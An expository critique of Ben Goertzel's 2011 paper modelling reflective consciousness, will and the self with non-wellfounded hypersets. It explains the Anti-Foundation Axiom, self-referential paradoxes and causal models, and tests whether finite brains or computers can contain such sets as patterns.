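# Goertzel's Hyperset Models of Self, Will and Reflective Consciousness

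## Sets that contain themselves, and why Goertzel used them

*Hyperset Models of Self, Will and Reflective Consciousness* (2011) is a paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (volume 3, number 1, pages 19–53). It proposes formal models of reflective consciousness, will and the phenomenal self. Reflective consciousness is awareness of being aware of something, as opposed to bare experience. Will is the feeling of deciding to do one thing and not another. The phenomenal self is the model that an organism builds of itself and uses to predict, explain and narrate what it does. Goertzel's core hypothesis is that all three have a circular structure, which the mathematics of hypersets captures. A hyperset is a set that may contain itself, directly or through its members. Goertzel holds that a finite brain or computer can contain a hyperset as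 a pattern, roughly a description simpler than the thing it describes, not that brains are made of hypersets. He acknowledged that he had not tested any of this when he wrote the paper.

The paper has drawn little published criticism. Objections without a named critic follow from Goertzel's own text or from standard set theory.

### Dropping the Axiom of Foundation

Most mathematicians take as their official starting point a list of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the Axiom of Choice, or ZFC. One of these, the Axiom of Foundation, forbids any set to be a member of itself. It also rules out longer loops, so if A contains B, then B cannot contain A, and it rules out endless chains in which each set contains the next. The axiom reflects a picture of sets as built in stages. The first stage has only the empty set, ∅. The next adds {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set,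 and later stages add sets whose members come from earlier stages. A set cannot contain itself because all its members must appear at an earlier stage than it does.

*Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the axiom of foundation plays no role in formalising ordinary mathematics and serves mainly to clarify what sort of thing a set is. Marco Forti and Furio Honsell studied a replacement, now called the Anti-Foundation Axiom (AFA), in 1983, and a 1988 book by the logician Peter Aczel made it well known.

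AFA treats graphs as pictures of sets. Each dot stands for a set and has an arrow to a dot for each of that set's members. A dot with no outgoing arrows stands for ∅. The set {∅, {∅}} needs three dots. The root has arrows to a dot for ∅ and a dot for {∅}, and the dot for {∅} has an arrow to the dot for ∅. Each dot is labeled with the set of the labels its arrows lead to, and the root's label is the set the graph pictures. If d(g) is the label of dot g, then d(g) = {d(h) : g → h}. A graph with a root from which a path leads to every other dot is called an accessible pointed graph, and AFA states that every such graph pictures exactly one set.

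The smallest interesting case has one dot and one arrow, which leaves the dot and returns to it. The labelling rule then demands a set whose only member is itself. Foundation rules out any such set. AFA supplies one, which usually goes by the name Ω:

Ω = {Ω}

The words "exactly one" in the axiom matter as much as the permission to draw loops. Two dots, a and b, with an arrow from each to the other give the equations a = {b} and b = {a}. Labelling both dots Ω makes both equations true, and since the graph has only one correct labelling, a and b are both Ω. Under AFA, a set's identity depends on its pattern of membership, not on its name. Two dots stand for the same set whenever each arrow from either dot can be matched with an arrow from the other, and the dots those arrows lead to can be matched in the same way, and so on. Logicians call such a matching a bisimulation.

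A circular set can be described by a graph or by a list of equations, and Aczel's Solution Lemma concerns the equations. Informally, if each unknown is set equal to a set whose members are unknowns or sets already known, the list has exactly one solution. So x = {∅, x} describes a single hyperset. Equations of other forms can have many solutions or none: every set solves x = x, and no set is equal to the set of its own subsets. Goertzel cites the lemma for the claim that AFA allows all the hypersets in his paper, but he does not write out the equations that would show it.

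Hypersets are as safe from contradiction as ordinary mathematics, because ZFC is consistent if and only if the theory that replaces Foundation with AFA is consistent. The proof works within ordinary set theory, using pointed graphs as sets and treating two graphs as equal when a bisimulation links their roots. All the axioms, including AFA, can then be proved as theorems about graphs. A reader who distrusts hypersets can therefore read every statement about them as shorthand for a statement about graphs with loops. This supports the consistency of the set theory behind Goertzel's models, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that hypersets would bring new power to the theory of mind.

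### A slip about Russell's paradox

The 2011 paper wrongly describes the Russell set as the set of all sets that contain themselves, and says the Axiom of Foundation was introduced to avoid it. The paradox that Bertrand Russell reported to Gottlob Frege in a June 1902 letter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Russell's Paradox*, concerns R, the set of all sets that do *not* contain themselves. It follows from this definition that R contains itself if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction. Goertzel's wording implies only that the set contains itself if and only if it contains itself, which is no paradox. He knew the right version, because he stated it correctly in his book chapter *Self-Generating Systems* (1994).

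The second half of the sentence is more misleading. Foundation cannot be what keeps Russell's paradox out, because adding an axiom cannot remove a contradiction that the other axioms already yield. ZFC avoids the paradox because it has no rule that turns every description into a set. Its Separation axiom only lets one select members from an existing set. When Russell's description is applied to the members of a given set, his argument shows only that the resulting subset is not a member of that set. This reasoning does not use Foundation, so it also holds under AFA. Hypersets therefore do not bring the paradox back, and it does not threaten Goertzel's models.

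### What f = f(f) amounts to

Goertzel begins his account of reflective consciousness with what he calls an old cliché, that consciousness is consciousness of consciousness. This can be approximated by an endless series that runs A, consciousness of A, consciousness of consciousness of A, and so on. Each item in the series is finite and is called an iterate. A circular equation seems to express the whole series in one line. The simplest such equation is f = f(f), which means that applying the function f to itself gives f. Goertzel notes that hyperset theory makes this equation consistent, but he doesn't elaborate. Working through it shows how little the equation contains.

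Set theory treats a function as a set of ordered pairs, with the input first and the output second; the squaring function, for example, contains the pair (2, 4). To say that f(f) = f is to say that the pair (f, f) is a member of f. The smallest function that could qualify contains that pair and nothing else:

f = {(f, f)}

Pairs are themselves sets. The standard recipe, due to Kuratowski, takes (a, b) to be {{a}, {a, b}}, which lets one tell the first item from the second. When both items are f, the set {f, f} is just {f}, since listing a member twice adds nothing, and the pair shrinks to {{f}}. Hence

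f = {{{f}}}

As a graph, this is a ring of three dots. If all three are labelled Ω, the rule holds at every dot, and because AFA allows only one labelling, f = Ω. The function that does nothing except return itself when given itself is therefore the one-dot loop again. Goertzel had done a version of this calculation in *Self-Generating Systems*, but he coded the pair differently, as {f, {f}}, and stopped at the resulting system of equations. The solution to that system is also Ω.

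Bigger functions satisfy the equation too. For any ordinary function g, such as the one that squares whole numbers, the Solution Lemma guarantees exactly one set f that consists of all the pairs in g together with the pair (f, f). Since f is not a whole number, the new pair does not conflict with the others, and f is still a function. It squares whole numbers and returns itself when given itself. The equation f = f(f) therefore has a solution for every ordinary function, including one that doubles numbers or a telephone directory, and it does not constrain what f does with any other input. Requiring the smallest solution creates the opposite problem, because if reflective consciousness were the smallest solution of such an equation and will the smallest solution of another, they would be the same set.

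Goertzel reaches the same conclusion without the calculation: the equation by itself "does not tell you much about consciousness". He next proposes that reflective consciousness is a hyperset that lies within its own "membership scope", meaning its members, their members, and so on down. But Ω also meets that condition, and he grants that the condition characterises reflective consciousness without defining it. Since circularity can't supply the content, he takes it from an idea in his 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern*, that the experience of being conscious of something goes with an intense pattern in one's state of mind corresponding to that thing. His definitions of consciousness and self combine circularity with correlation, and his definition of will combines it with causal implication.

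There are other ways besides AFA to get functions that apply to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Non-wellfounded Set Theory* mentions a suggestion by Forster and by Paulson to keep Foundation and change the definition of pairs. Goertzel seems to have chosen AFA for convenience, and his argument doesn't seem to need a stronger reason.

### From common knowledge to consciousness

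Goertzel came to hypersets well before he published these models. In *Self-Generating Systems* he recalls that his work on ecosystems and brains had made him want sets that contained themselves, and that he spent a long time looking for ways around the problem before he found Aczel's book in the MIT Bookstore. He took the word "hyperset" from Jon Barwise and Larry Moss's article *Hypersets* (1991). He first applied hypersets to systems whose parts act on one another to produce new parts, such as a soup of organic molecules. The systems theorist George Kampis had complained that such systems resist formal description because no mathematical function can belong to its own domain. Goertzel replied that AFA allows a function to do so.

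In Chapter 11 of the same book, *Chaotic Logic* (1994), Goertzel turns to minds. Two people stare into each other's eyes. Each sees the other looking, sees that the other has noticed this, and so on without end. Goertzel sums this up as X = I look at her look at X. He then borrows a card puzzle from Barwise and John Etchemendy's book *The Liar*. Claire and Max each hold an ace. If Dana asks each of them whether they know that the other has an ace, both say no, however often she repeats the question. Dana then announces that at least one of them has an ace, which both already knew from their own cards, and asks again. Both still say no, but Claire can now reason that if Max had no ace, he would have concluded from the announcement that she had one, and would have said yes. She therefore knows that Max has an ace, and Max works out the same about her.

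Dana's announcement turned something that each of them knew into common knowledge, meaning that each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Following Barwise, Goertzel wrote this as X = everyone in the group knows both X and s, where s is the known fact. He proposed that a thing is real for a group when a formula of this kind is a pattern in the group. The 2011 paper credits *Chaotic Logic* with the argument that hypersets can model reflective consciousness, but the formulas in chapter 11 of that book are about shared reality. Their form, a statement that appears among the things it is about, carries over to the models of reflective consciousness. In an early answer to the objection that no brain can finish an infinite regress, the chapter also suggests that the first twenty steps may be enough for the formula to count as a pattern in them.

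In *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), Goertzel instead modelled consciousness with octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and added a reflective "inner eye" to the loop of perception and thought. He returned to hypersets on 19 February 2008 in a blog post, *Characterizing Consciousness and Will in Terms of Hypersets* (2008), which he presents as a train of thought from dinner the night before. The post already contains his circular definitions of consciousness and will, almost word for word as he later printed them. It also offers an analogy that helps in reading his later work on the subject: hypersets are not in the mind, just as differential equations are not in the world, but both may be useful for describing what goes on there.

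The 2011 paper added a definition of the self, which the 2008 post lacked. It also added a numerical measure of pattern to support the claim about finite systems, and an account of how the structures might arise in OpenCog, the open-source AI framework that Goertzel and his colleagues were building. The post required a conscious mind to have an informal internal language able to express simple hypersets, but the paper allowed that language to be implicit, so a pigeon might qualify without representing any of the mathematics. Goertzel's later overview, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), still cites the paper.

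Goertzel encountered the link between consciousness and self-reference at thirteen, in the writings of Douglas Hofstadter, and later in *Laws of Form* by G. Spencer-Brown. In 1986, when he was a nineteen-year-old doctoral student, the mathematician Louis Kauffman mailed him a hand-drawn manuscript called *Sign and Space*, which he says cemented his enthusiasm. He credits the biologist Francisco Varela too, who had put the psychiatrist R. D. Laing's tangled interpersonal "knots" into a formal language that permits self-reference. He complains that these predecessors mostly stop after noticing an infinite recursion in consciousness, and do not go on to model particular mental phenomena in terms of correlation, causation and pattern. Such modelling does seem to be what he adds. He also says he had found no earlier use of hypersets for consciousness, but his search missed *The concept of strong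 and weak virtual reality*, which had linked the two in 2003.

### The hard problem, and two ways to read the models

The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of how subjective experience is fundamentally connected with physical structures and processes. Goertzel sets this question aside. He assumes that experiences correlate with physical structures and asks which structures go with which experiences. With an answer, someone would know which structures to look for in a brain or a program, but still could not explain why anything with those structures would have experiences.

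Goertzel wants the models to suit readers with different views of what subjective experience is, and he discusses two. A materialist (his example is Daniel Dennett) holds that experiences are simply certain physical structures and dynamics. This reader should take "subjective experience" to mean a situation in which a system reports having one, and can test the models by checking whether the hyperset patterns appear in systems that make such reports. A panpsychist, who holds that mind is a fundamental feature of everything, takes the phrase literally and checks the models by combining scientific analysis with introspection.

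Goertzel is a panpsychist. He holds that every pattern is conscious to some degree, so even rocks and roaches have some form of experience, and that people and parrots have one particular variety in addition. He knows the standard difficulty, which goes back to William James, of explaining how the consciousnesses of many neurons could add up to one. He considers this a technical matter, less serious than explaining how experience could come out of matter that has none. Many philosophers would disagree, but the hyperset models do not depend on who is right. They are meant to separate reflective consciousness from other kinds of experience, which a theory can attempt whether or not panpsychism is true.

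Goertzel counts dogs, pigs and pigeons among the reflectively conscious animals and leaves out worms, but neither of his two methods can check this division, because these animals lack language. A materialist following his instructions would have to check a pigeon's hypersets against its reports of experience, and a pigeon makes no reports that would settle the matter. The panpsychist has a similar problem, since nobody can introspect on a pigeon's behalf.

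## The three definitions: consciousness, will and self

Each of Goertzel's three definitions is a statement that contains itself. Let R stand for "S is reflectively conscious of X", where S is a mind and X is anything it might be conscious of. Definition 4 in the 2011 paper equates R with the declarative content that R correlates with "X is a pattern in S". Declarative content is Goertzel's term for a statement in a formal language that allows statements inside other statements. In Definition 5, on will, W stands for "S wills X" and is the declarative content that W causally implies "S does X". In Definition 6, on the self, F stands for "X is part of S's phenomenal self" and is the declarative content that F correlates with "X is a persistent pattern in S over time".

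### Ben and the money tree

Goertzel's example for Definition 4 is a man called Ben who is reflectively conscious of his inner image of a money tree. Let P be the statement that this image is a pattern in Ben. Then

R = [R correlates with P]

Since R stands for everything in the brackets, one can put the whole statement in place of the R inside them, as often as one likes:

R = [[R correlates with P] correlates with P]

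R = [[[R correlates with P] correlates with P] correlates with P]

On the first line, Ben's consciousness of the money tree is correlated with the tree's presence in his mind. On the second, that correlation is itself correlated with the tree's presence. The third is hard to put into English, and it is unclear whether anyone has ever had that thought.

In Definition 4 the object is always the tree, and on none of the three lines is Ben conscious of being conscious. This differs from the old cliché about consciousness of consciousness, in which the object changes at each step, from the tree to the consciousness of the tree and so on. To get that, one would have to replace X with Ben's consciousness of the tree, which gives a different statement. If Definition 4 captures anything reflective, it must be because the statement is about Ben's consciousness, so that when Ben has it in mind he is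 thinking about his own consciousness. Goertzel includes this in his explanation of the definition, where he writes that being reflectively conscious of a tree means having declarative knowledge of the correlation in one's mind. But the definition itself does not require Ben to have anything in mind, which is an important omission.

He also suggests that standard predicate calculus, the ordinary language of formal logic, is rich enough to express declarative content. It can express any finite number of brackets, but a formula is a finite string of symbols, so it cannot contain itself as a part. In *Characterizing Consciousness and Will in Terms of Hypersets* he had more carefully asked for a language that permits circular inclusion.

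### The same loop three times

Goertzel does not write his definitions as set equations, but the translation is easy:

R = (correlates, R, (pattern, X, S))

W = (causes, W, (does, S, X))

F = (correlates, F, (persistent pattern, X, S))

The round brackets denote ordered lists, which set theorists build out of sets just as they build ordered pairs. All three equations have the form y = (a, y, b), where a is a relation and b is a plain claim about S and X. Under AFA there is exactly one such y for each choice of a and b, so Goertzel is right that the axiom allows his hypersets. The smallest solution of f = f(f) is Ω, but R, W and F are not Ω as long as a and b are ordinary sets, and different choices of a or b give different sets.

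The three definitions differ only in their labels. Changing "correlates" to "causes" and "pattern" to "does" turns the definition of consciousness into the definition of will. Adding "persistent" to the definition of consciousness turns it into the definition of self. The loop is the same in all three, and set theory treats "correlates" as a mere name. Suppose someone defined "S owns X" as the declarative content that "S owns X" correlates with "S has a receipt for X". AFA supplies a hyperset for this too, with the same shape as R, but nobody would conclude that ownership is a kind of awareness. Distinguishing consciousness from will, or either of them from ownership, requires an account of correlation, causation, patterns and actions.

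The likeness between R and F is deliberate. Goertzel says that self is to long-term memory as reflective consciousness is to short-term memory. Ben's image of the money tree may last a few seconds, whereas his representation of his parrot, Goertzel's example of a part of the self, lasts for years. A mind's self is then its reflective consciousness of what persists in it. This is a neat idea, but Definition 4 doesn't mention short-term memory, and a persistent pattern is still a pattern, so the definition covers the parrot as well as the money tree. Making the analogy true would require limiting Definition 4 to patterns that are strong at the moment. Goertzel's wider theory does link consciousness to intense patterns and to attention, but he left both out of the definition.

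Definition 7 refines Definition 6 by requiring X to be a persistent pattern in S's declarative, procedural and episodic memory, which hold facts, skills and past events. Goertzel ties each kind of memory to one use of the self: procedural to prediction, declarative to explanation, and episodic to storytelling, where the self is a fictional character "based on a true story". He does not make clear whether X must persist in all three kinds of memory. If it must, then Ben's ability to ride a bicycle may not be part of his self, because it may exist only as a skill. If one kind is enough, the multiplication table qualifies as part of a self as much as the parrot does.

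### Can the facts make the statement true?

AFA guarantees that R exists as a set, but not that R is true, and whether Ben is conscious of the money tree depends on whether R is true. A comparable sentence is "this sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that the truth-teller leads to no contradiction, unlike the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". One can consistently suppose the truth-teller either true or false, and no fact about the world favours either answer.

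In *Reconciling Austinian and Russellian Accounts of the Liar Paradox*, the logician King (1994) distinguishes a claim's existence from its truth. His work builds on *The Liar*, in which Barwise and Etchemendy used AFA to model claims about themselves. In King's version, a simple claim is a list containing a relation, the things it relates, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the relation holds. AFA allows the list to contain itself. The claim is true if the list belongs to a separate collection of facts. Goertzel supplies the lists but not the collection, so his readers have to work out which facts would make R true.

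One could read "correlates with" as "is true exactly when". If the money tree is a pattern in Ben, R then reduces to "R is true", the truth-teller. If it isn't, R reduces to "R is not true", the liar, and the definition is contradictory.

Goertzel presumably means something looser, that two things tend to go together over many occasions, which requires both of them to vary. Suppose the correlation is a lasting fact about Ben. R is the statement that this correlation holds, so R is either true on every occasion or false on every occasion. Something that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so R is always false, and Ben is never reflectively conscious of the money tree. R could vary if the correlation were measured over only the last few minutes, but then whether Ben is conscious of the tree now would depend on what happened a few minutes ago and not on whether the tree is in his mind.

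The definition does much better if Ben has to hold the content, as Goertzel's explanation suggests. The equation becomes

R = (holds, S, (correlates, R, (pattern, X, S)))

Ben is now reflectively conscious of the tree whenever he has the circular statement in mind, whether or not it is true. He can have it in mind at some times and not at others, and psychologists could in principle find out when. But a computer that stored the statement would also seem to be reflectively conscious of the tree, unless having a statement in mind takes more than storing it.

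However, Goertzel writes of declarative *knowledge*, and nobody can know something false. If the statement must be true as well as held by Ben, the truth-teller problem returns. Suppose that Ben has the statement in mind mostly when the tree is a pattern in him. If he is reflectively conscious of the tree on those occasions, the correlation exists and the statement is true, so he knows it and is therefore reflectively conscious of the tree. If he is never reflectively conscious of the tree, there is no correlation and the statement is false, so he cannot know it and is therefore never reflectively conscious of the tree. Both accounts are consistent with every fact about Ben's brain. The most workable version of Definition 4 therefore seems to be the one that requires Ben only to hold the statement.

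Some philosophers would deny that there is anything for him to hold. Aoyama, in *Barwise and Etchemendy's Theory of Truth*, argues that sentences such as "I know this" and "I believe this" express no proposition when "this" means the very proposition that the sentence expresses. To find out what proposition "I believe this" expresses, one must first find out what "this" refers to, which is that same proposition, so the search never ends. Aoyama was writing about *The Liar*, not about Goertzel, but R seems open to the same objection. It wouldn't help that R also contains P, because Aoyama also rejects "this proposition is expressible in English using fewer than twelve words", which has other content too. The objection would fail against circular sets, since AFA identifies all the sets in a loop at once, but it has more force against circular thoughts. Someone who holds R presumably has some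 grasp of its content, yet every attempt to spell out that content leads back to R.

Goertzel's best reply comes from a later paper. *Characterizing Human-Like Consciousness* (2014) describes the three definitions as ideal forms that the recursive structures in real minds approximate. Ben then needs only a few levels of the unfolding, with something else in place of the innermost R. If that innermost statement is about ordinary, unreflective awareness of the tree, it has a truth value, and so does everything built on it. Replacing R in this way removes both the regress and the truth-teller.

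But the reply also moves the substance of the theory to the innermost statement, which the definitions don't specify. R is also an odd ideal, because it has no definite truth value to approximate, whereas an ideal gas has a definite pressure that real gases can come close to. If "correlates with" means "is true exactly when" and the tree is not a pattern in Ben, each extra level reverses the truth value of the one before. The reply works as a defence of R as a description of structure, but it does not make R a test for consciousness.

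### Will and causal implication

Goertzel's example for Definition 5 is Ben willing himself to kick a soccer ball. If "causally implies" meant a plain "if … then", W would be the sentence "if W is true, then Ben kicks the ball". This is a Curry sentence, which leads to paradox even without the word "not". Suppose that W is true. Then the kick follows from W, so Ben kicks the ball. This shows that if W is true, Ben kicks the ball. That conditional is W itself, so W is true, and Ben kicks the ball. The same reasoning would prove any other statement put in place of the kick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists.

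Goertzel avoids this problem because his causal implication is weaker. It requires that A *predictively implies* B, meaning that B often follows A, and that there is a *plausible causal mechanism*. By his test, there is such a mechanism if, after deleting from your knowledge every particular case in which you saw B follow A, you would still have fairly strong reason to expect B after A. For example, if you deleted every match you have seen struck, what you know about friction and chemistry would still lead you to expect a flame. For a single event, such as this kick, one estimates the probability from the classes of events it belongs to.

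This test is too easy to pass. A falling barometer often precedes a storm. Even if you deleted every case in which you saw the two together, you would still know that low pressure makes barometers fall and brings storms, so you would still expect a storm when the barometer fell. By Goertzel's definition, the falling barometer causally implies the storm, even though pushing the needle down does not affect the weather.

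Formal causal models handle this case. In *Causality* (2000), the computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. He models an intervention on a variable by deleting its equation and setting its value directly. He writes P(storm | do(barometer falls)) for the probability of a storm when someone forces the needle down. This can differ from P(storm | barometer falls), the probability when someone sees the needle fall. Epidemiologists and economists use these models to work out what a treatment or policy would do.

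Goertzel supports his claim that causality is a psychological notion by asserting that no branch of science has causation in its formal language. That was already untrue in 2011, because formal causal models such as Pearl's existed. He could limit the assertion to fundamental physics, where the case is stronger and where Bertrand Russell had argued something similar in 1912. He could also point out that somebody has to choose the variables in a Pearl model. But choosing the variables doesn't let us choose the result of pushing the needle.

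Goertzel's account of free will relies on his claim about science. He does not think that will adds anything magical to rules and randomness, but he dislikes calling it an illusion, because will and physics belong to different levels of description. The equations of physics give a short account of how cells and molecules behave, and the idea of will gives a mind a short account of its own choices. Ben's decision can therefore cause his kick in the language of the mind, even if physical laws and chance determine everything his neurons do. This position is respectable, and it does not require the claim about science, since one could hold that causes are real at the level of minds, just as they are in epidemiology.

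Goertzel is also pleased that his definitions imply that people experience their acts of will as causes. But he wrote causal implication into Definition 5, which made this conclusion almost inevitable.

### Why deciding seems to cause acting

Goertzel had an earlier theory of free will, which he calls virtual multiverse modelling. He had a version in circulation by early 2004 and gave it a chapter in *The Hidden Pattern* (Goertzel, 2006). The name comes from quantum theory, but the idea works equally well with classical physics. A brain cannot predict the world or itself with certainty, so it keeps a model with a branch for each thing that might happen. When one of them happens, the model collapses to that branch.

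Suppose a man is wondering whether to kiss his neighbour. Part A of his brain will settle the matter. Part B models part A, and because the outcome is uncertain, the model has one branch with the kiss and one without. B may evaluate the kiss as a bad idea and so change what A does, but this takes several subjective moments. When A settles on an action, B's model collapses to one branch within a single subjective moment. Part C records the order of the collapse and the action. In the slow case, it correctly records that the collapse came first. In the fast case, it cannot resolve the order, so it records the same order as in the slow case. The man ends up with the impression that his decisions always cause his actions, when often the action was settled before he felt he had decided.

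Goertzel cites the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who found that the neural signals that trigger an action often come before the conscious decision to act. He also draws on Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. Gazzaniga showed the command to stand up only to one woman's right hemisphere. She stood and said it was because she wanted a soda. That explanation came from her left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not received the command. Goertzel concludes that the brain also invents reasons for its collapses.

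The Libet evidence is weaker than it once looked. Scientific American's *Dispatch from the Desert of Consciousness Research, Part 2* notes that Libet's subjects had to press a button and could choose only when, so the experiment hardly tests decision-making. It also reports that the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger thinks the early part of the brain signal Libet measured may reflect random fluctuations rather than a decision already made. If Schurger is right, Goertzel loses some of his evidence, but this would not refute his theory, because a decision and the awareness of it could still fall within one subjective moment. Gazzaniga's patients show that people can be wrong about why they acted, but not that people with intact brains usually are.

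The 2008 post connects this theory to Definition 5. It adds that part B can model itself and its own effect on actions. B then represents the statement W about itself, and Goertzel says it may do so whether or not closer study of the brain would support the causal claim. So for will, he accepts that S may hold the content even when it is false. The same reading rescues Definition 4, but unfortunately he did not carry the point over into the 2011 paper. The post still leaves a problem, because it takes S to be part B. Definition 5 then requires part B to kick the ball, but the one who kicks it is Ben.

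In the theory's fast case, part A produces both the action and the feeling of decision, just as low pressure produces both the storm and the barometer's falling needle. A feeling that arrives just before the movement could therefore pass Goertzel's test for causal implication without affecting the movement. Pearl's test would be to change the feeling while leaving part A alone and see whether the man still kisses his neighbour.

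### A pigeon, a climber and a paralysed arm

A pigeon that sees a grain of corn has a pattern in its brain that corresponds to the grain, but Definition 4 also requires content about the pigeon's own consciousness. Goertzel allows this content to be implicit, so that the pigeon can meet the definition, and he defends this by a comparison with logic. Pigeons reason without applying any explicit rule of Boolean logic, yet Boolean logic is still present in their brains as a component of the patterns there, and hypersets may be present in the same way. But the same argument would apply to a worm that withdraws when touched unless it is feeding, because Boolean logic describes its behavior too, and Goertzel does not think that worms are reflectively conscious. To distinguish the pigeon from the worm, he would need evidence that pigeons keep track of their own states. If a pigeon reliably declined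 the trials on which it was about to make a mistake, that would be some initial evidence.

A climber can be so absorbed in a rock face that she has no thought of herself, while the next hold is an intense pattern in her mind. Goertzel accepts that people in such a state of "flow" forget themselves, and that some meditators also go beyond self-awareness. If reflective consciousness means having the circular content actively in mind, the climber is conscious of the rock but not reflectively conscious, which seems right. But the looser standard that counts the pigeon as reflectively conscious also counts the climber, since she surely has the content implicitly and could report it if a friend called up to her. It is hard to see how one standard could include the pigeon and exclude the climber.

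She is a difficult case for will, too, because she chooses each hold well without any feeling of deciding. O'Brien (2004) raised this point in *Re: free will and consciousness*, a mailing-list reply to an early version of the virtual multiverse theory. Athletes who are "in the zone" seem to weigh possible futures without being conscious of it, so such modelling probably happens in many parts of the brain that have nothing to do with the feeling of will. Goertzel can answer that Definition 5 covers only the feeling of deciding, but then it leaves out much of what people do on purpose.

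Paralysis poses a different kind of problem for Definition 5. Suppose a woman tries to raise her arm, unaware that an anaesthetic has just blocked the nerves. She wills the movement and nothing happens. Definition 5 can accommodate this case, because causal implication only requires the movement to follow *often*, and all her life it has. But suppose she has been paralysed for ten years. Willing no longer predicts movement, and she knows it, so the content of W is false and she doesn't believe it. She can still try to raise her arm if a doctor asks her to, but under Definition 5 she is not willing it to rise, whether the content must be true or she only has to believe it. Goertzel could let X be the effort, or the command her brain sends, instead of the movement. "S does X" would then be true again, but this would almost eliminate the gap between willing and doing that the definition was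 meant to bridge.

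## Can a finite brain or computer contain a hyperset?

Brains and computers are finite, but in the 2011 paper Goertzel calls hypersets infinite and uncomputable. If minds needed uncomputable things, that would support Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's view that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce. Goertzel disagrees with them and argues that a finite system can contain a hyperset as a pattern, or at least as a component of patterns.

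Goertzel makes the problem look harder than it is. The hypersets in his definitions have finite graphs, although some other hypersets have infinite ones. The graph of Ω is one dot and one arrow, and those of R, W and F are each a small loop with a few labels, as long as S and X are just names. A computer can store such a graph in a few bytes by keeping a record that holds its own address. In Python, a list can contain itself. An ordinary laptop could therefore contain a hyperset if that only meant storing its graph.

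But Goertzel also wants to attribute hypersets to pigeons, which presumably store no such graphs. He therefore needs a looser sense of "contain", which he takes from his theory of patterns.

### From patterns to hypersets

Goertzel holds that a mind is the set of patterns in a system, and that some patterns belong to the set more strongly than others. A pattern is a representation of something that is simpler than the thing itself, such as a short program that prints a large image. Now suppose that a finite system contains the series

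C, G(C), G(G(C)), G(G(G(C))), …

up to some number of steps k. C might be Ben's image of the money tree, and G might be "awareness of". The hyperset X = G(X) has a small graph with a loop in it. A program can read this graph, go round the loop k times and write out the first k iterates. If the hyperset and the program together are simpler than the series, the pair is a pattern in the system. The hyperset is then a subpattern, Goertzel's term for a component that occurs within patterns.

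The last step, from subpattern to mind, depends on a change of definition. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel counted only patterns as parts of a mind. He added subpatterns in 2011 because this made it simpler to describe how hypersets relate to minds. He regards the choice as mere semantics, but under the older definition the pair would belong to Ben's mind and the hyperset by itself would not.

### Scoring a pattern

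Goertzel gives a formula for how strongly something is a pattern. If P is the candidate pattern and E is the thing it represents, then

intensity of P in E = (1 − d(F(P), E)) × (c(E) − c(P)) / c(E)

F(P) is what P produces, and d is the distance between that product and E. The function c measures complexity, for example as a length in bits. The first factor is larger when P reproduces E more accurately, and the second is larger when P is simpler relative to E. If P is more complex than E, the second factor counts as zero.

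Suppose a log of 20 nested iterates takes up 2,000 bits, and a pair of 300 bits reproduces it exactly. The distance is zero, so the intensity is (2,000 − 300) / 2,000, or 0.85. The hyperset's subpattern intensity is the total intensity of the patterns that contain it, divided by the total intensity of all patterns in the log. If the log had only two patterns, each with intensity 0.85, and one of them contained the hyperset, the subpattern intensity would be 0.5.

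The formula fails when the copy is imperfect. Goertzel suggests measuring the distance between A and B as the length of the shortest program that computes A from B plus the length of the shortest program that computes B from A. Each program takes at least one bit, so two different strings are at least two bits apart, and the first factor is −1 or lower. A pair whose output was 20 bits from the log would score about −16, although it describes the log almost perfectly. The version in *The Hidden Pattern* avoids this by dividing the distance by c(E), which would give the same pair a score of 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84. Goertzel could easily correct this slip, but he does need to, because recordings of brains always contain noise.

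A more serious problem is that a hyperset can count as a subpattern without doing anything. Suppose a short program prints a photograph of a rock. We can pair the program with Ω and have it ignore Ω. The pair is still much shorter than the photograph, so it is a pattern in the photograph, and Ω is a subpattern because it is part of the pair. The same argument applies to R, so by this definition Ben's reflective consciousness of the money tree is a subpattern of the photograph.

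Goertzel could answer that the degree would be tiny, but he gives no threshold, and it would be difficult to set one. Anyone can lengthen a program with bits it never uses. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible versions while barely lowering their intensity, so programs nearly as long as the photograph would make up almost all of the total, and the hyperset's share would depend mostly on them.

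Goertzel had already noticed this excess of patterns in *The Hidden Pattern*, noting that even a black square contains a huge number of them. He proposed keeping only patterns that score at least as well as anything similar. This would probably remove the pair with the idle Ω, because the program scores better without Ω. But it also requires a hyperset to make some description shorter, or at least no longer.

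### Twenty steps or endlessly many

An ordinary finite rule, "start with C and apply G 20 times", reproduces the 2,000-bit log as well as the pair does. Both the rule and the pair have to specify C, G, the number 20 and an instruction to repeat. In the pair, the hyperset supplies G and the repetition, but the program must supply C and the number 20, because X = G(X) has no innermost term and no stopping point. There is no general reason to expect the pair to be shorter than the rule.

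A finite log cannot show that the nesting is endless. A string of twenty 3s can be described as the first twenty decimal digits of one third, or just as twenty 3s. Both descriptions are short and correct, but nobody could tell from the string alone that it had anything to do with fractions. Goertzel says that if a number of iterates are present in Ben, the hyperset will be present as a subpattern. At most, this means that the hyperset is one of several good descriptions of those iterates.

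A loop is a better description of a system when the system follows a rule with no built-in limit. English speakers can put "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence, including one that already begins that way. They lose track after a few rounds, but linguists do not write a rule that allows exactly four, since people with a pencil can keep going. If Ben similarly reached more levels of awareness whenever he had more memory, a loop would describe him better than "apply G three times." This would be evidence for something like Goertzel's view, but it would not require a hyperset, because a grammar can generate sentences of every finite length without containing an infinite sentence.

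### Simple to whom?

Goertzel defends his claim by arguing that simplicity is relative to an observer. If an observer finds some hypersets simpler than some computer programs, then hypersets can be subpatterns in a computer for that observer. Someone used to thinking in loops might need only 280 bits for the pair and 300 for the finite rule.

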